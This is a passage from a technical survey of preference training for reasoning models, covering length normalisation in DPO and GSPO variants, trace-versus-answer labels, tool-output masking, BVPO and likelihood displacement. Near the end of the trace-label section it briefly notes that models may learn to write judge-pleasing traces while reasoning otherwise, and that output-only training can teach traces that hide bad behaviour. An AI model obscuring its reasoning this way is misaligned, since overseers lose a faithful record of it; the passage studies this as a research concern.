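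*Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) provides some direct evidence against dividing by length. Its variant of DPO gives tokens unequal weights, and in an ablation, adding length normalisation significantly lowered scores on two chat benchmarks, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. But the paper also notes that normalisation effectively reduces β, and by the conversion above, β falls by a factor of hundreds. Unless β is tuned again, a test of normalisation therefore also measures the effect of changing β.

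### The same dispute in reinforcement learning

A similar argument arises in reinforcement learning, where the experiments do involve long reasoning traces. In large systems, the responses come from a slightly older version of the model, $\mu$. To correct for this, the algorithm can weight each response by the importance ratio $W=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\mu(y\mid x)$. The logarithm of $W$ is a sum of one log-ratio per token, just like $\ell(y)$ with $\mu$ as the reference model, so $W$ becomes extremely large or small on long traces. GSPO, a relative of GRPO that works with whole sequences, normalises for length by using $W^{1/|y|}$ instead.

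Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *VESPO* that GSPO's length normalisation discards the information the sequence ratio is supposed to carry. Suppose the log-probability per token rises by an average of 0.01 in both a 200-token response and a 12,000-token response. The short response becomes about 7 times as probable under the new model as under the old one, and the long response about 10⁵² times as probable. GSPO gives both a weight of 1.01, so a short sequence that is slightly off-policy counts the same as a long one that is severely off-policy. For any fixed sequence ratio, the weight approaches 1 as length grows, so the correction disappears.

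Their own method, VESPO, leaves $W$ unnormalised and passes it through a smooth function:

$$\phi(W)=W^{c_1}e^{c_2(1-W)}$$

This weight equals 1 for an on-policy response, never rises much above 1.2 at the paper's settings, and falls towards zero when $W$ is far from 1 in either direction. With the settings for successful responses ($c_1=2$, $c_2=3$), even the 200-token example has a weight below one in a million. VESPO is designed to produce an effect very like saturation, in which a response has almost no effect on training once the model has moved far enough on it.

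Shen and colleagues tested length normalisation on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with sequences of up to 16,384 tokens. Training was stable without normalisation. The gradient spiked at intervals when they normalised by the square root of the length, and training collapsed after about 350 steps when they normalised by the full length. They report that long sequences came to dominate the gradient and made the outputs even longer. In their main comparison, VESPO averaged 70.0% on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 59.1% for GSPO.

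The case for dropping examples is weaker in DPO than in reinforcement learning. Dropping a stale response in reinforcement learning does little harm, because the response is poor evidence about the current model and a fresh one soon replaces it. DPO uses a fixed set of pairs, so a pair of long traces that drops out after a 1% change is not replaced.

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, find a length bias in GSPO too, but one that makes outputs shorter. They look at a different place in the formula. GSPO's gradient for a response is

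$$W^{1/|y|}\,A\,\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

where the advantage $A$ is positive for responses that did better than their group and negative for the others. Because of the $1/|y|$ in front of the sum, tokens in short correct responses get a strong push and tokens in long wrong ones a weak penalty. The first effect favours short answers and the second favours long ones, and in GRPO, which also averages over tokens, the two roughly balance. GSPO upsets the balance by clipping, which excludes whole responses whose ratio has moved too far, and in practice excludes more wrong responses than right ones. The right ones then dominate and the model learns to be brief.

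LUSPO corrects GSPO by multiplying each response's term by its length, which cancels the $1/|y|$. On the validation set, a 7-billion-parameter model's responses averaged 3,940 tokens with LUSPO and 2,611 with GSPO, while a 30-billion-parameter model's averaged 11,014 and 6,757. The larger model scored 83.6% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, with LUSPO and 76.7% with GSPO.

Shen and colleagues found that length normalisation made outputs longer until training collapsed, while the other group found that it made them shorter. The formulas explain much of this difference. GSPO uses length twice, as the exponent on $W$ and as the factor in front of the token gradients. LUSPO removes the factor and keeps the exponent. The normalised variant, as Shen and colleagues write its gradient, also has the exponent without the factor, so it resembles LUSPO more than GSPO. Both LUSPO and this variant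 produced longer outputs, but LUSPO stayed stable and gained accuracy, possibly because it still clips any response whose normalised ratio leaves the narrow range from 0.998 to 1.0025.

Length-normalised DPO always makes both changes, because the gradient of a mean also contains the factor $1/|y|$. Its weight therefore does not reflect how far a long sequence has moved as a whole, which Shen and colleagues object to, and the tokens of long responses get weaker gradients, which Liu and colleagues object to. The drift towards shorter responses in GSPO need not carry over, because length-normalised DPO has no clipping to change the balance between right and wrong responses, and every pair contains one of each.

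## Should the preference apply to the trace, the answer or both?

The losses in the last section treat the trace and the answer as one sequence, but most preference labels come from a judge or program that checks only the answer. A loss that matched these labels would compare the two answers' total probabilities, summed over every trace that could lead to them, but nobody can compute those totals. The usual substitute is to train on the one trace the model wrote before each answer. This is noisy, and although it is exactly right on average at the first training step, it becomes less accurate as the model changes.

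From here on, $r$ is the trace and $y$ is the answer alone.

### The objective that fits an answer-only label

A model can reach the same answer through many different traces, so the answer's probability is a sum over all of them:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_r \pi_\theta(r,y\mid x)=\sum_r \pi_\theta(r\mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x,r)$$

In *From Noisy Traces to Stable Gradients*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) call DPO with these probabilities the marginal preference loss and treat it as the ideal. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, there are about 10²⁰⁷⁰⁰ possible traces of 4,000 tokens, so summing over them all is infeasible.

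One could sample traces and average $\pi_\theta(y\mid x,r)$ over them. This works for a short answer like "77" but badly for a 300-token answer, because the model would hardly ever write the same 300 tokens after a different trace, so almost every sample adds almost nothing to the average.

Another option is to optimise a bound. *Language Models are Hidden Reasoners* (2024) treats the trace as a hidden variable and introduces a separate distribution $q$ that proposes traces. The standard inequality for this setting is

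$$\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{r\sim q}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,r)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(r\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(r\mid x)\big)$$

Raising the lower bound on the right-hand side is a sensible way to make a known good answer more probable. But DPO also has to make the rejected answer less probable, and reducing the lower bound doesn't guarantee that that answer's probability falls.

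In practice there are four options. Three of them change which log-ratio goes into the margin, and one changes the label.

| Option | Log-ratio of each response | What the label judges |
|---|---|---|
| Joint loss | $\log\pi_\theta(r,y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(r,y\mid x)$ | Usually the answer |
| Answer tokens only | $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,r)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x,r)$ | The answer |
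| Empty trace | $\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x,\varnothing)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x,\varnothing)$ | An answer $y'$ written without thinking |
| Trace labels | Same as the joint loss | The trace, perhaps with the answer |

### What a single trace estimates

The joint loss looks like a crude stand-in for the marginal one, since it replaces an astronomically large sum with a single term. Its gradient is much better than that suggests. Since $\nabla p=p\,\nabla\log p$,

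$$\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_r\frac{\pi_\theta(r,y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(r,y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{r\sim\pi_\theta(r\mid x,y)}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(r,y\mid x)\big]$$

The fraction is the probability that the model wrote trace $r$, given that it ended with answer $y$. So the marginal gradient is the average of the joint gradient over the traces that lead to $y$, weighted by this probability. When the model writes a trace and then an answer, the trace is already a draw from the conditional distribution for that answer, so sampling requires no special procedure.

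At the first step, every pair has weight $\sigma(-m) = 1/2$ under both the joint and the marginal loss. The joint gradient is therefore an unbiased estimate of the marginal gradient, provided that the model itself wrote the traces and that pairs were selected only by their answers. Filtering out long traces violates the second condition.

The estimate drifts after the first training step because the fixed dataset no longer matches the model's mixture of traces. Suppose the model can reach "56" for 7 × 8 in two ways. It recalls the times table and answers 56 with joint probability 0.30, or it adds up eight sevens and answers 56 with joint probability 0.10. The answer's total probability is 0.40, and 75% of the sampled traces that end in 56 use recall. If training moves the two joint probabilities to 0.45 and 0.05, the answer's probability rises to 0.50 and recall accounts for 90% of it, but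 the dataset still has the old mixture of 75% recall and 25% addition.

The weights go wrong as well. The answer's own log-ratio is log(0.50/0.40) = +0.22. A pair whose chosen response uses addition has a joint log-ratio of log(0.05/0.10) = −0.69, so the loss treats the chosen answer as having lost ground when it has gained some. Averaged over the old mixture, the joint log-ratio is +0.13. The shortfall of 0.09 follows a general rule:

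$$\mathbb{E}_{r\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(r\mid x,y)}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(r,y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(r,y\mid x)}\right]=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(r\mid x,y)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(r\mid x,y)\big)$$

The KL term measures how much the model's way of reaching the answer has changed. It accumulates over the tokens of the trace, so it can become large on long traces even when the answer's probability has hardly changed. The chosen and rejected responses each have this term, and the two only partly cancel.

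Periodically sampling new traces limits the drift. *Thinking LLMs* (2024) does this, and is probably the cleanest early test of the joint loss with answer-only labels. Researchers at Meta and two universities prompted Llama 3 8B Instruct to write its thoughts before responding, and sampled eight outputs per instruction. A reward model scored only the responses, and the researchers paired the best and worst outputs, including the thoughts, for DPO. They ran up to four rounds, each with 5,000 new instructions and new samples from the current model. For comparison, they trained the same model the same way without thoughts.

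Thinking lowered the model's win rate at first. On AlpacaEval 2, with a correction for length, the untrained model won 24.9% of comparisons when it answered directly and 16.4% with the thought prompt that later gave the best results. After one round of training, the thinking model still trailed the direct model, with 31.0% against 37.6%. After two rounds it led by 44.9% to 41.1%, and its best score was 52.5%, against 48.4% for the best direct model. So labels on responses can improve how a model uses thoughts that no judge has read. However, these thoughts were short drafts and self-evaluations, and the experiment did not test training on the response tokens alone.

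The derivation doesn't cover recipes in which two other models write the pairs, as in SmolLM3 and Olmo 3. Those traces aren't sampled from the model being trained, so the joint gradient is biased for the marginal objective from the start. But the marginal objective probably isn't the right target there. The responses are labelled by which model wrote them, so the label applies to the trace as much as to the answer, and the joint loss fits it directly.

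### Leaving out what the tools wrote

If the model calls tools, the trajectory also contains text that it did not write. Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, worked out what DPO should do with it. Let $a_h$ be what the model writes in round $h$, $s_h$ everything before that, and $o_h$ the tool's output. The probability of the trajectory is a product of the model's probabilities for each $a_h$ and the tool's probabilities for each $o_h$. The tool behaves in the same way whichever model calls it, so its probabilities cancel in the log-ratio:

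$$\ell(\tau)=\sum_h\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_h\mid s_h)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_h\mid s_h)}$$

Summing the language model's log-probabilities over every token in the transcript is a mistake, because it replaces the tool's real behaviour with the model's predictions of the tool's output. Those predictions change during training, so they do not cancel.

Cancelling the tool's probabilities is still not quite enough to justify the loss. When Xiong and colleagues repeat the DPO derivation over several rounds, the reward of a trajectory comes out as

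$$R(x,\tau)=\beta\,\ell(\tau)+U(x)+\sum_h\Big(U(s_{h+1})-\mathbb{E}_{o_h}\big[U(s_{h+1})\big]\Big)$$

where $\ell$ now uses the optimal model and $U(s)$ is the value that this model can expect from point $s$ onwards. $U(x)$ depends only on the prompt and drops out of the comparison, as $Z(x)$ did. The last sum measures luck: how much better or worse each tool output was than the model could have expected. A Python interpreter returns the same result for the same code, so the sum is zero and the loss is exact. With a simulated user or a search engine whose results vary, some trajectories win because of a lucky output, and the loss gives the credit to the model's own tokens.

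The implementation is simple. Training code gives tool tokens the label −100, which excludes them from the loss, and leaves them in the context so that later tokens can depend on them. Xiong and colleagues compared this with DPO that counted every token, on trajectories of up to 2,048 tokens and six rounds:

| Model | GSM8K, all tokens | GSM8K, tool outputs masked | MATH, all tokens | MATH, tool outputs masked |
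|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 81.7 | 83.9 | 48.9 | 51.2 |
| CodeGemma 1.1 7B | 79.1 | 81.5 | 48.9 | 50.1 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 79.8 | 82.3 | 45.1 | 47.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.2 | 86.3 | 53.1 | 54.5 |

Masking helped in all eight comparisons, by one to two and a half points. The researchers suspect that long error messages from badly written code cause much of the harm when masking is absent, because an unmasked loss trains the model to predict them.

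The same rule is now standard in reinforcement learning. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, applies it by segment, counting thoughts, tool calls and the final answer but not tool results or retrieved passages. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains a model to query databases, masks the returned rows, in part to keep the model from memorising them. It also leaves them out of the importance ratio, the closest counterpart of DPO's log-ratio. The harm from ignoring the rule seems to depend on the setting. In *Tool-Star* (2025), removing the mask from a 3-billion-parameter model with several tools made its reward collapse to the minimum of −1, whereas earlier single-tool experiments had found no such collapse.

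If the loss is length-normalised, the token count in the denominator should also exclude tool outputs. Otherwise, a trajectory gets a weaker training signal just because a search returned a long page.

### Training on the answer tokens only

The joint log-ratio is the log-ratio of the trace plus that of the answer given the trace. An answer-only loss keeps only the second part. The trace stays in the context, but its tokens don't contribute to the log-ratio. This removes nearly all of the per-token terms, and most of the saturation and length bias with them.

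Computing the loss only on the answer tokens, conditional on the trace, removes most of what one would want to teach a reasoning model. The gradient of the answer's marginal log-likelihood averages $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(r\mid x)+\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,r)$ over traces $r$, and the first term is what makes useful traces more probable. Without it, traces change only as a side effect of changes to shared parameters.

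An answer-only loss can even encourage the model to contradict its own reasoning. In the first section's example, the model adds up the primes below 20, counts 9 among them and gets 86. If this is the rejected response, the loss lowers the probability of "86" immediately after a trace that has just concluded 86. This conflict doesn't arise when the preference concerns the answer's tone, format or level of detail, so an answer-only loss seems reasonable in those cases.

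In *Reasoning Matters*, Kong, Fang and colleagues (2026) found that the joint loss worked mainly on the answer in models that reason about images, even though the trace contains most of the tokens. They tracked training with OPA-DPO, an existing method that applies DPO to complete responses to reduce hallucination, and measured the trace and the answer separately. The gap between the trained model and the reference grew faster on the answers. They then built pairs in which both responses had the same trace and only the answers differed, so the trace's terms cancelled in the loss. Training on these pairs gave about the same rate of hallucinated objects as the original method. After OPA-DPO, traces still contained more hallucinations than answers, and answers had none when the trace before them had none.

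On this evidence, a loss on both the trace and the answer can behave much like a loss on the answer alone. This is plausibly because features of good answers recur across pairs and add up, while most differences between two traces are accidental and average out. The same may not hold for mathematics, where the final answer may be a single number and nearly everything that can improve is in the trace.

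To put more pressure on the trace, Kong and colleagues add a second loss, which holds the preferred answer fixed and changes the trace before it:

$$m_{\mathrm{RC}}=\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x,r_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x,r_w)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x,r_l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x,r_l)}\right)$$

The good trace $r_w$ comes from a tree search with a verifier. The bad one is an ordinary sampled trace with the 20% of its tokens that attend most to the image deleted. The full method, RC-DPO, adds this loss to the joint one with a weight of 0.1.

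RC-DPO was tested on four models with about 7 billion parameters, using captions for 300 images. On R1-Onevision, it reduced the share of captions that mentioned an object not in the image from 36.7% to 21.7%, while OPA-DPO raised it to 40.0%. On MM-Eureka, RC-DPO reduced the share from 34.0% to 21.3%, and OPA-DPO reduced it to 29.0%. RC-DPO also had better training data than its rivals, but in the ablation, removing the new loss hurt results more than removing either data method.

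It is unclear whether this would carry over to long mathematical traces. The added loss makes the answer depend more heavily on the trace, but only the joint loss directly trains the model to write better traces. The added loss also lowers the probability of the right answer after a damaged trace, while a model that has to recover from its own mistakes over thousands of tokens may need that probability raised. Even on captions, the results got worse at weights above 0.1.

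### Mixing in an empty trace

Bias–Variance Optimized Preference Optimization (BVPO) addresses the noise from sampling traces. Zhu and colleagues observe that the joint gradient for a given pair of answers depends heavily on which traces accompany them, so they mix it with a gradient that involves no traces.

The second gradient comes from an empty-trace loss. The model gets the same prompts with thinking switched off, by means of a think block that closes as soon as it opens, and writes a new set of answers. A reward model ranks these, and ordinary DPO trains on the best and the worst. If $g_t$ is the gradient with traces and $g_e$ the one without, BVPO uses

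$$g_c=\alpha\,g_t+(1-\alpha)\,g_e$$

In supervised fine-tuning, this can teach the model to stop producing reasoning, so *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) masks the empty think block to avoid rewarding the model for producing it. In DPO, both responses contain the same closing tag after the same prefix, so the tag's contribution to the loss cancels. With length normalisation, the cancellation is no longer exact when the responses differ in length.

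For fixed answers, $g_e$ has no randomness from traces, so the mixture's variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(g_c)=\alpha^2\,\mathrm{Var}(g_t)$$

At α = 0.5, the variance falls by three quarters. Multiplying $g_t$ by one half alone would reduce the variance by the same amount, but it would also halve the signal. The mixture is an improvement only if $g_e$ points in roughly the right direction and replaces the lost signal.

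Zhu and colleagues therefore choose α to minimise the mean squared distance from the true marginal gradient, which is squared bias plus variance. Let $\varepsilon_t$ and $\varepsilon_e$ be the errors of $g_t$ and $g_e$, meaning their differences from the true marginal gradient. The best value, cut off at 0 and 1, is

$$\alpha^*=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\varepsilon_e\cdot(\varepsilon_e-\varepsilon_t)\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\|\varepsilon_e-\varepsilon_t\|^2\big]}$$

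With this α, the mixture is never worse than the better of the two gradients. The formula becomes easier to read at the first training step, where the joint gradient has no bias. For fixed answers, the error of the empty-trace gradient is a constant bias $b_e$, and with $V$ for the variance of $g_t$,

$$\alpha^*=\frac{\|b_e\|^2}{\|b_e\|^2+V}$$

The noisier the traces, the more weight the empty-trace gradient should get, and the more misleading the empty-trace gradient, the less.

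Nobody can calculate this α, because $b_e$ is the distance from a gradient that involves the intractable sum. The experiments used α = 0.5, which is optimal when the squared bias equals the variance. It has a lower error than either gradient alone only if the squared bias and the variance are within a factor of three of each other. If the variance is 4 and the squared bias is 1, for example, the optimum is α = 0.2, with an error of 0.8. At α = 0.5 the error is 1.25, compared with 1 for the empty trace alone.

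Batches make the choice even harder. Averaging over 128 pairs divides the variance from trace sampling by 128 but leaves any bias the pairs share. A mixture that is right for one pair could therefore give the empty trace far too much weight in a batch. The paper's convergence result has a similar gap, because minimising the squared error minimises the bound on training error only at the largest learning rate the theorem allows. At lower rates, variance matters less and bias matters more.

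### How well BVPO works

The experiments used three models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on reasoning traces, without preference training: R1-Qwen-7B, R1-Qwen-1.5B and the newer R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. Each model generated five responses to every prompt from UltraFeedback, a set of general chat prompts. ArmoRM, a reward model, scored the answers without the traces, and the highest and lowest became a pair. Training ran for one epoch with batches of 128 and a limit of 4,096 tokens per sequence. The Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2 figures below are win rates with thinking switched on, and the AlpacaEval 2 figures are corrected for length. The last column averages six mathematics benchmarks.

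| Model | Training | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | None | 16.3 | 18.4 | 60.5 |
| | SimPO | 19.0 | 20.2 | 60.4 |
| | DPO | 19.1 | 20.4 | 61.0 |
| | BVPO | 24.2 | 25.5 | 62.3 |
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | None | 4.4 | 6.3 | 44.7 |
| | SimPO | 5.5 | 8.4 | 45.9 |
| | DPO | 5.1 | 8.0 | 47.8 |
| | BVPO | 8.7 | 9.4 | 48.7 |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | None | 65.4 | 39.6 | 74.7 |
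| | SimPO | 69.2 | 44.9 | 75.2 |
| | DPO | 68.7 | 44.3 | 75.2 |
| | BVPO | 71.5 | 45.9 | 76.1 |

BVPO has the highest scores throughout this table. Its lead over DPO on chat is substantial for the 7-billion-parameter model and smaller for the other two. In mathematics, its lead is about one point for each model, reported without error bars, and DPO scored slightly higher with all three models on one of the six benchmarks, MATH-500. Still, training on chat preferences did not harm mathematical reasoning.

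The results give weaker support to the explanation that BVPO works by reducing variance. BVPO trains on a second set of pairs that plain DPO apparently doesn't get, so it trains on about twice as much data. There is no run with the empty-trace loss alone or with a different α. Either would have helped separate the effect of lower variance from that of extra training in writing good answers.

Zhu and colleagues show that thinking makes outputs more variable. They sampled five responses per question with and without thinking, and compared the variance of the log-probabilities. Thinking multiplied the variance by 10.17 for R1-Qwen-7B and by 3.68 for R1-Qwen-1.5B, but by only 1.23 for the newest model. BVPO's lead over DPO on Arena-Hard falls in the same order, from 5.1 points to 3.6 to 2.8. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and BVPO still led by 2.8 points on the newest model, where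 thinking added little variance for it to remove, which suggests that something else contributes to the lead.

The measurement is also indirect. DPO subtracts the reference model's log-likelihood from the policy's, so every log-ratio is zero at the start of training, however improbable the trace. The theory concerns the variance of the gradient, which the paper doesn't measure.

The benefit is easiest to interpret when users switch thinking off. In that mode, DPO lowered the newest model's Arena-Hard score from 65.2 to 61.6, while BVPO raised it to 66.8. If a model has to work in both modes, it makes sense to train it in both, whatever the effect on variance.

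None of these experiments tested very long traces. On these chat prompts the trace made up only 55% to 64% of the tokens, and the 4,096-token limit is less than a third of the average response length in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning stage. Longer traces should be noisier, which favours BVPO's approach, but an answer written without thinking is probably also a worse guide to a problem that needs 15,000 tokens of work. There seems to be no independent replication yet.

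One can also reduce variance without adding bias. *LLaDA 1.5* (2025) does this for diffusion language models, which fill in masked text instead of writing from left to right, and whose likelihoods DPO can only estimate by sampling. For reasoning models, the equivalent would be to average the joint gradient over several traces that end in the same answer. Four traces would cut the variance to a quarter, the same as BVPO at α = 0.5, with no bias at the first step. This is practical for "77", which many samples will share, though each extra trace requires another long pass through the model. For a free-form answer, a second trace that leads to exactly the same text is very hard to find.

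### Labels that judge the trace

All of this assumes that the preference label is based only on the answer. Zhu and colleagues justify this choice by noting that traces are long and full of trial and error. *Thinking LLMs* adds that no available judge could evaluate thoughts, and that users care about the response.

Good answers are only a rough sign of good traces, however. In *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to score the traces and answers of Qwen3 models of several sizes. The correlations between the two scores ranged from 0.459 to 0.503, so answer scores accounted for about a fifth to a quarter of the variation in trace scores. This may be an overestimate, because the same judge gave both scores.

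The method starts from ordinary preference pairs. GPT-4o reads each pair and lists the considerations that made the preferred response better, such as a constraint in the user's request. During reinforcement learning, another model scores how well each new trace addresses these considerations. The trace earns a bonus only for the part of its score that the quality of the answer doesn't predict. For each of five base models, the version trained with the bonus beat the version trained without it in head-to-head comparisons on three sets of chat prompts, by 7.7 to 10.9 points on average.

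This scoring does not depend on reinforcement learning. One could pair two responses whose answers score about the same but whose traces score differently, and apply the joint loss, though Liu, Guo and colleagues did not try this. A version that requires less work is to reject a pair when the trace has obvious faults. Xiong and colleagues noticed that their models sometimes gave a memorised correct answer after faulty reasoning, so they discarded winning trajectories in which the last tool output before the answer reported a bug that the model had ignored.

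Rewarding traces for how they look can also make them a less reliable record of the model's reasoning, because the model may learn to write traces that the judge rates highly while reaching its answers in some other way. Leaving the trace out of the label reduces this pressure but does not remove it. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2026) shows that training on outputs alone can teach a model to write traces that hide bad behaviour.

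## Why can the probability of the preferred trace fall during training?

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' log-ratios, so it can fall while both responses become less probable, whichever tokens it covers. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment*. Because a model's probabilities sum to one, the probability lost by these two responses goes to other responses.

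*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) proves that the DPO loss does not control how a model divides probability between the dataset's responses and other text. For a model that minimises the loss, multiplying the probability of each of the dataset's responses to a prompt by 0.01 and giving the remaining probability to any other text leaves the loss unchanged.

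In this section, $y_w$ and $y_l$ are whole responses, including any trace, and $\ell_w$ and $\ell_l$ are their log-ratios.

### A three-token example

Suppose each response is a single token from a vocabulary of three. The logits are θ for the preferred token, 2θ for the rejected token and 0 for the third. Training starts at θ = 0.

| Token | Logit | Probability at θ = 0 | Probability at θ = −1 |
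|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | θ | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Rejected | 2θ | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Other | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The chosen logit minus the rejected one is −θ, so moving θ from 0 to −1 raises this gap from 0 to 1 and lowers the loss. It also makes the chosen token less probable and doubles the probability of a token that was in no preference comparison. DPO keeps lowering θ. At θ = −5, the gap is 5 and the chosen token's probability is below 1%.

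With a separate logit for each token, the model could reach the same gap of 1 by raising the chosen logit by 0.5 and lowering the rejected one by 0.5. The probabilities would then be 0.51, 0.19 and 0.31. The chosen token's probability falls in the table because a single parameter controls both logits. Real language models have billions of parameters, but they use the same ones for every response.

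### How the rejected response pulls down the chosen one

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, work out what one small training step does to each response. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two log-likelihoods and $\eta$ the learning rate. Then

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\approx\eta\beta\,\sigma(-m)\big(\|g_w\|^2-g_w\cdot g_l\big)$$

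$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\approx\eta\beta\,\sigma(-m)\big(g_w\cdot g_l-\|g_l\|^2\big)$$

The change in each response's probability depends on the other's gradient. Yuan and colleagues call this dependence gradient entanglement. The chosen response becomes more probable only if $g_w\cdot g_l$ is smaller than $\|g_w\|^2$. In the three-token example at θ = −1, the gradient is 0.58 for the chosen token and 1.58 for the rejected one. Their product is 0.91 and the square of the chosen token's gradient is 0.33, so the chosen token's probability keeps falling. Both responses can become more probable if the rejected response's gradient is smaller, but Yuan and colleagues often found that it was larger.

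The product is large when the two responses have a lot in common. To show this, they trained GPT-2 small to label tweets by sentiment. When the responses were just "Positive" and "Negative", the chosen one became more probable. When the same words followed both labels, the chosen response became less probable, and it fell further when the shared ending was longer. Their analysis assumes that the model gives the ending's tokens a lower probability after the wrong label. A token's gradient is larger when its probability is lower, so the downward push on the shared words from the rejected response outweighs the upward push from the chosen one.

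Two sampled traces share notation, stock phrases and many intermediate results, so their gradients could overlap a good deal even though the traces seldom have identical endings.

Pal and colleagues, who proposed a remedy called DPOP in 2024, had blamed pairs that differ by only a few edits. Razin and colleagues found that edit distance predicted the fall poorly. Their own measure uses hidden embeddings, the vectors from which a model predicts each next token. With $H_w$ and $H_l$ for the sums of these vectors over the two responses, the score is

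$$\mathrm{CHES}=H_w\cdot H_l-\|H_w\|^2$$

This is similar to the condition on gradients, but uses embeddings instead. When models were trained on sets of 512 chat pairs with different scores, the probability of the chosen responses always fell further for sets with higher scores. For the sets with the lowest scores, it rose.

The score depends on length because it uses sums. If the average embedding is about the same vector $\bar h$ in both responses, the score is roughly $|y_w|\,(|y_l|-|y_w|)\,\|\bar h\|^2$. It is strongly positive for a chosen trace of 4,000 tokens and a rejected one of 12,000, and strongly negative if the lengths are swapped. Razin and colleagues also found that the rejected response was often the longer one in high-scoring pairs from chat data. With summed log-ratios, the chosen trace's probability is therefore at particular risk of falling when that trace is short and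 the rejected one is long. Length normalisation should remove most of this effect, because it divides the rejected gradient by the rejected length.

Displacement can occur even when a model is trained on a single prompt with one-token responses. Razin and colleagues tested this setup and recorded the largest fall in the preferred token's probability at any point in training. When Llama 3 8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03. When OLMo 1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, while the probability of "Yes" rose sharply. Their explanation is similar to the three-token example. The model multiplies one hidden embedding by a fixed-length vector for each token, and moving the embedding away from "Never" also moves it away from "No".

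Kim and colleagues found that training on a single pair worked as intended, but training on a whole batch lowered the probability of many chosen responses. They measured only one gradient step, which may explain the difference. Related pairs seem to worsen displacement but not to be necessary for it.

### Where the lost probability goes

Lowering the probability of a rejected token also redistributes probability among the other tokens. Ren and Sutherland (2024) call this the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. It matters for long traces because the chosen and rejected texts soon diverge, and after that, training pushes down each rejected token without pushing up a chosen token in the same context.

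Suppose the model has four options at some position in the rejected trace, and the trace contains the least likely one. A gradient step that lowers this token's log-probability also raises every other logit, in proportion to that token's current probability. With a step size of 1, the result is:

| Token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| C | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| D (rejected) | 0.01 | 0.002 |

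D's probability was already close to zero, so it could barely fall. The most probable continuation still gains 0.09, nearly all of it from B and C. If the chosen trace continues with B at a similar point, its probability falls too.

Ren and Sutherland prove that, in the simple case of logistic regression, the most probable of the other tokens always gains probability. The effect is strongest when the model's distribution is already concentrated on a few tokens and the rejected token is improbable. Off-policy pairs are more likely to contain improbable rejected tokens because another model wrote them. During off-policy DPO, every response that Ren and Sutherland tracked became less probable, and longer SFT beforehand made the decline worse. Rejected traces from a much smaller model, as in SmolLM3 and Olmo 3, could well trigger the same effect.

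Two later works develop this analysis. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes squeezing to directions in which the loss curves steeply, and proposes an optimiser that penalises this curvature. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to GRPO, which also lowers the probability of wrong responses, and derives a score for identifying harmful tokens before an update.

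Nobody seems to have tested any of these explanations on long reasoning traces. Razin and colleagues used single tokens and chat answers, Yuan and colleagues used Reddit summaries and sentiment labels, and Ren and Sutherland used ordinary preference data. The mechanisms require only shared parameters and a softmax, so they should also operate in long traces, but the size of their effects there is unknown.

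### Why mathematics is exposed

Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the lost probability goes to responses as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones. A chat reply can open with "Sure" or "Certainly" and be equally good. But after "7 × 8 =", only "56" is correct, so any probability it loses goes almost entirely to wrong answers.

Small drops in probability at such points compound over a long trace. If a solution has 50 decisive steps and the model gets each right with probability 0.99, it gets them all right 61% of the time. At 0.98 per step, this falls to 36%. A reasoning model can catch some of its errors, so the actual drop in accuracy should be smaller.

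A fall in probability matters less for a whole trace than for a single step, because many different traces solve the same problem. Training can make one correct trace less probable and another more probable without reducing accuracy. The effect of squeezing probably depends on the problem, because the continuation that gains probability is the one the model already rated most probable, which is usually right on easy problems but often wrong on hard ones.

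### Adding a likelihood term

The best evidence from mathematics comes from Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), who add an imitation term for the chosen response in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*:

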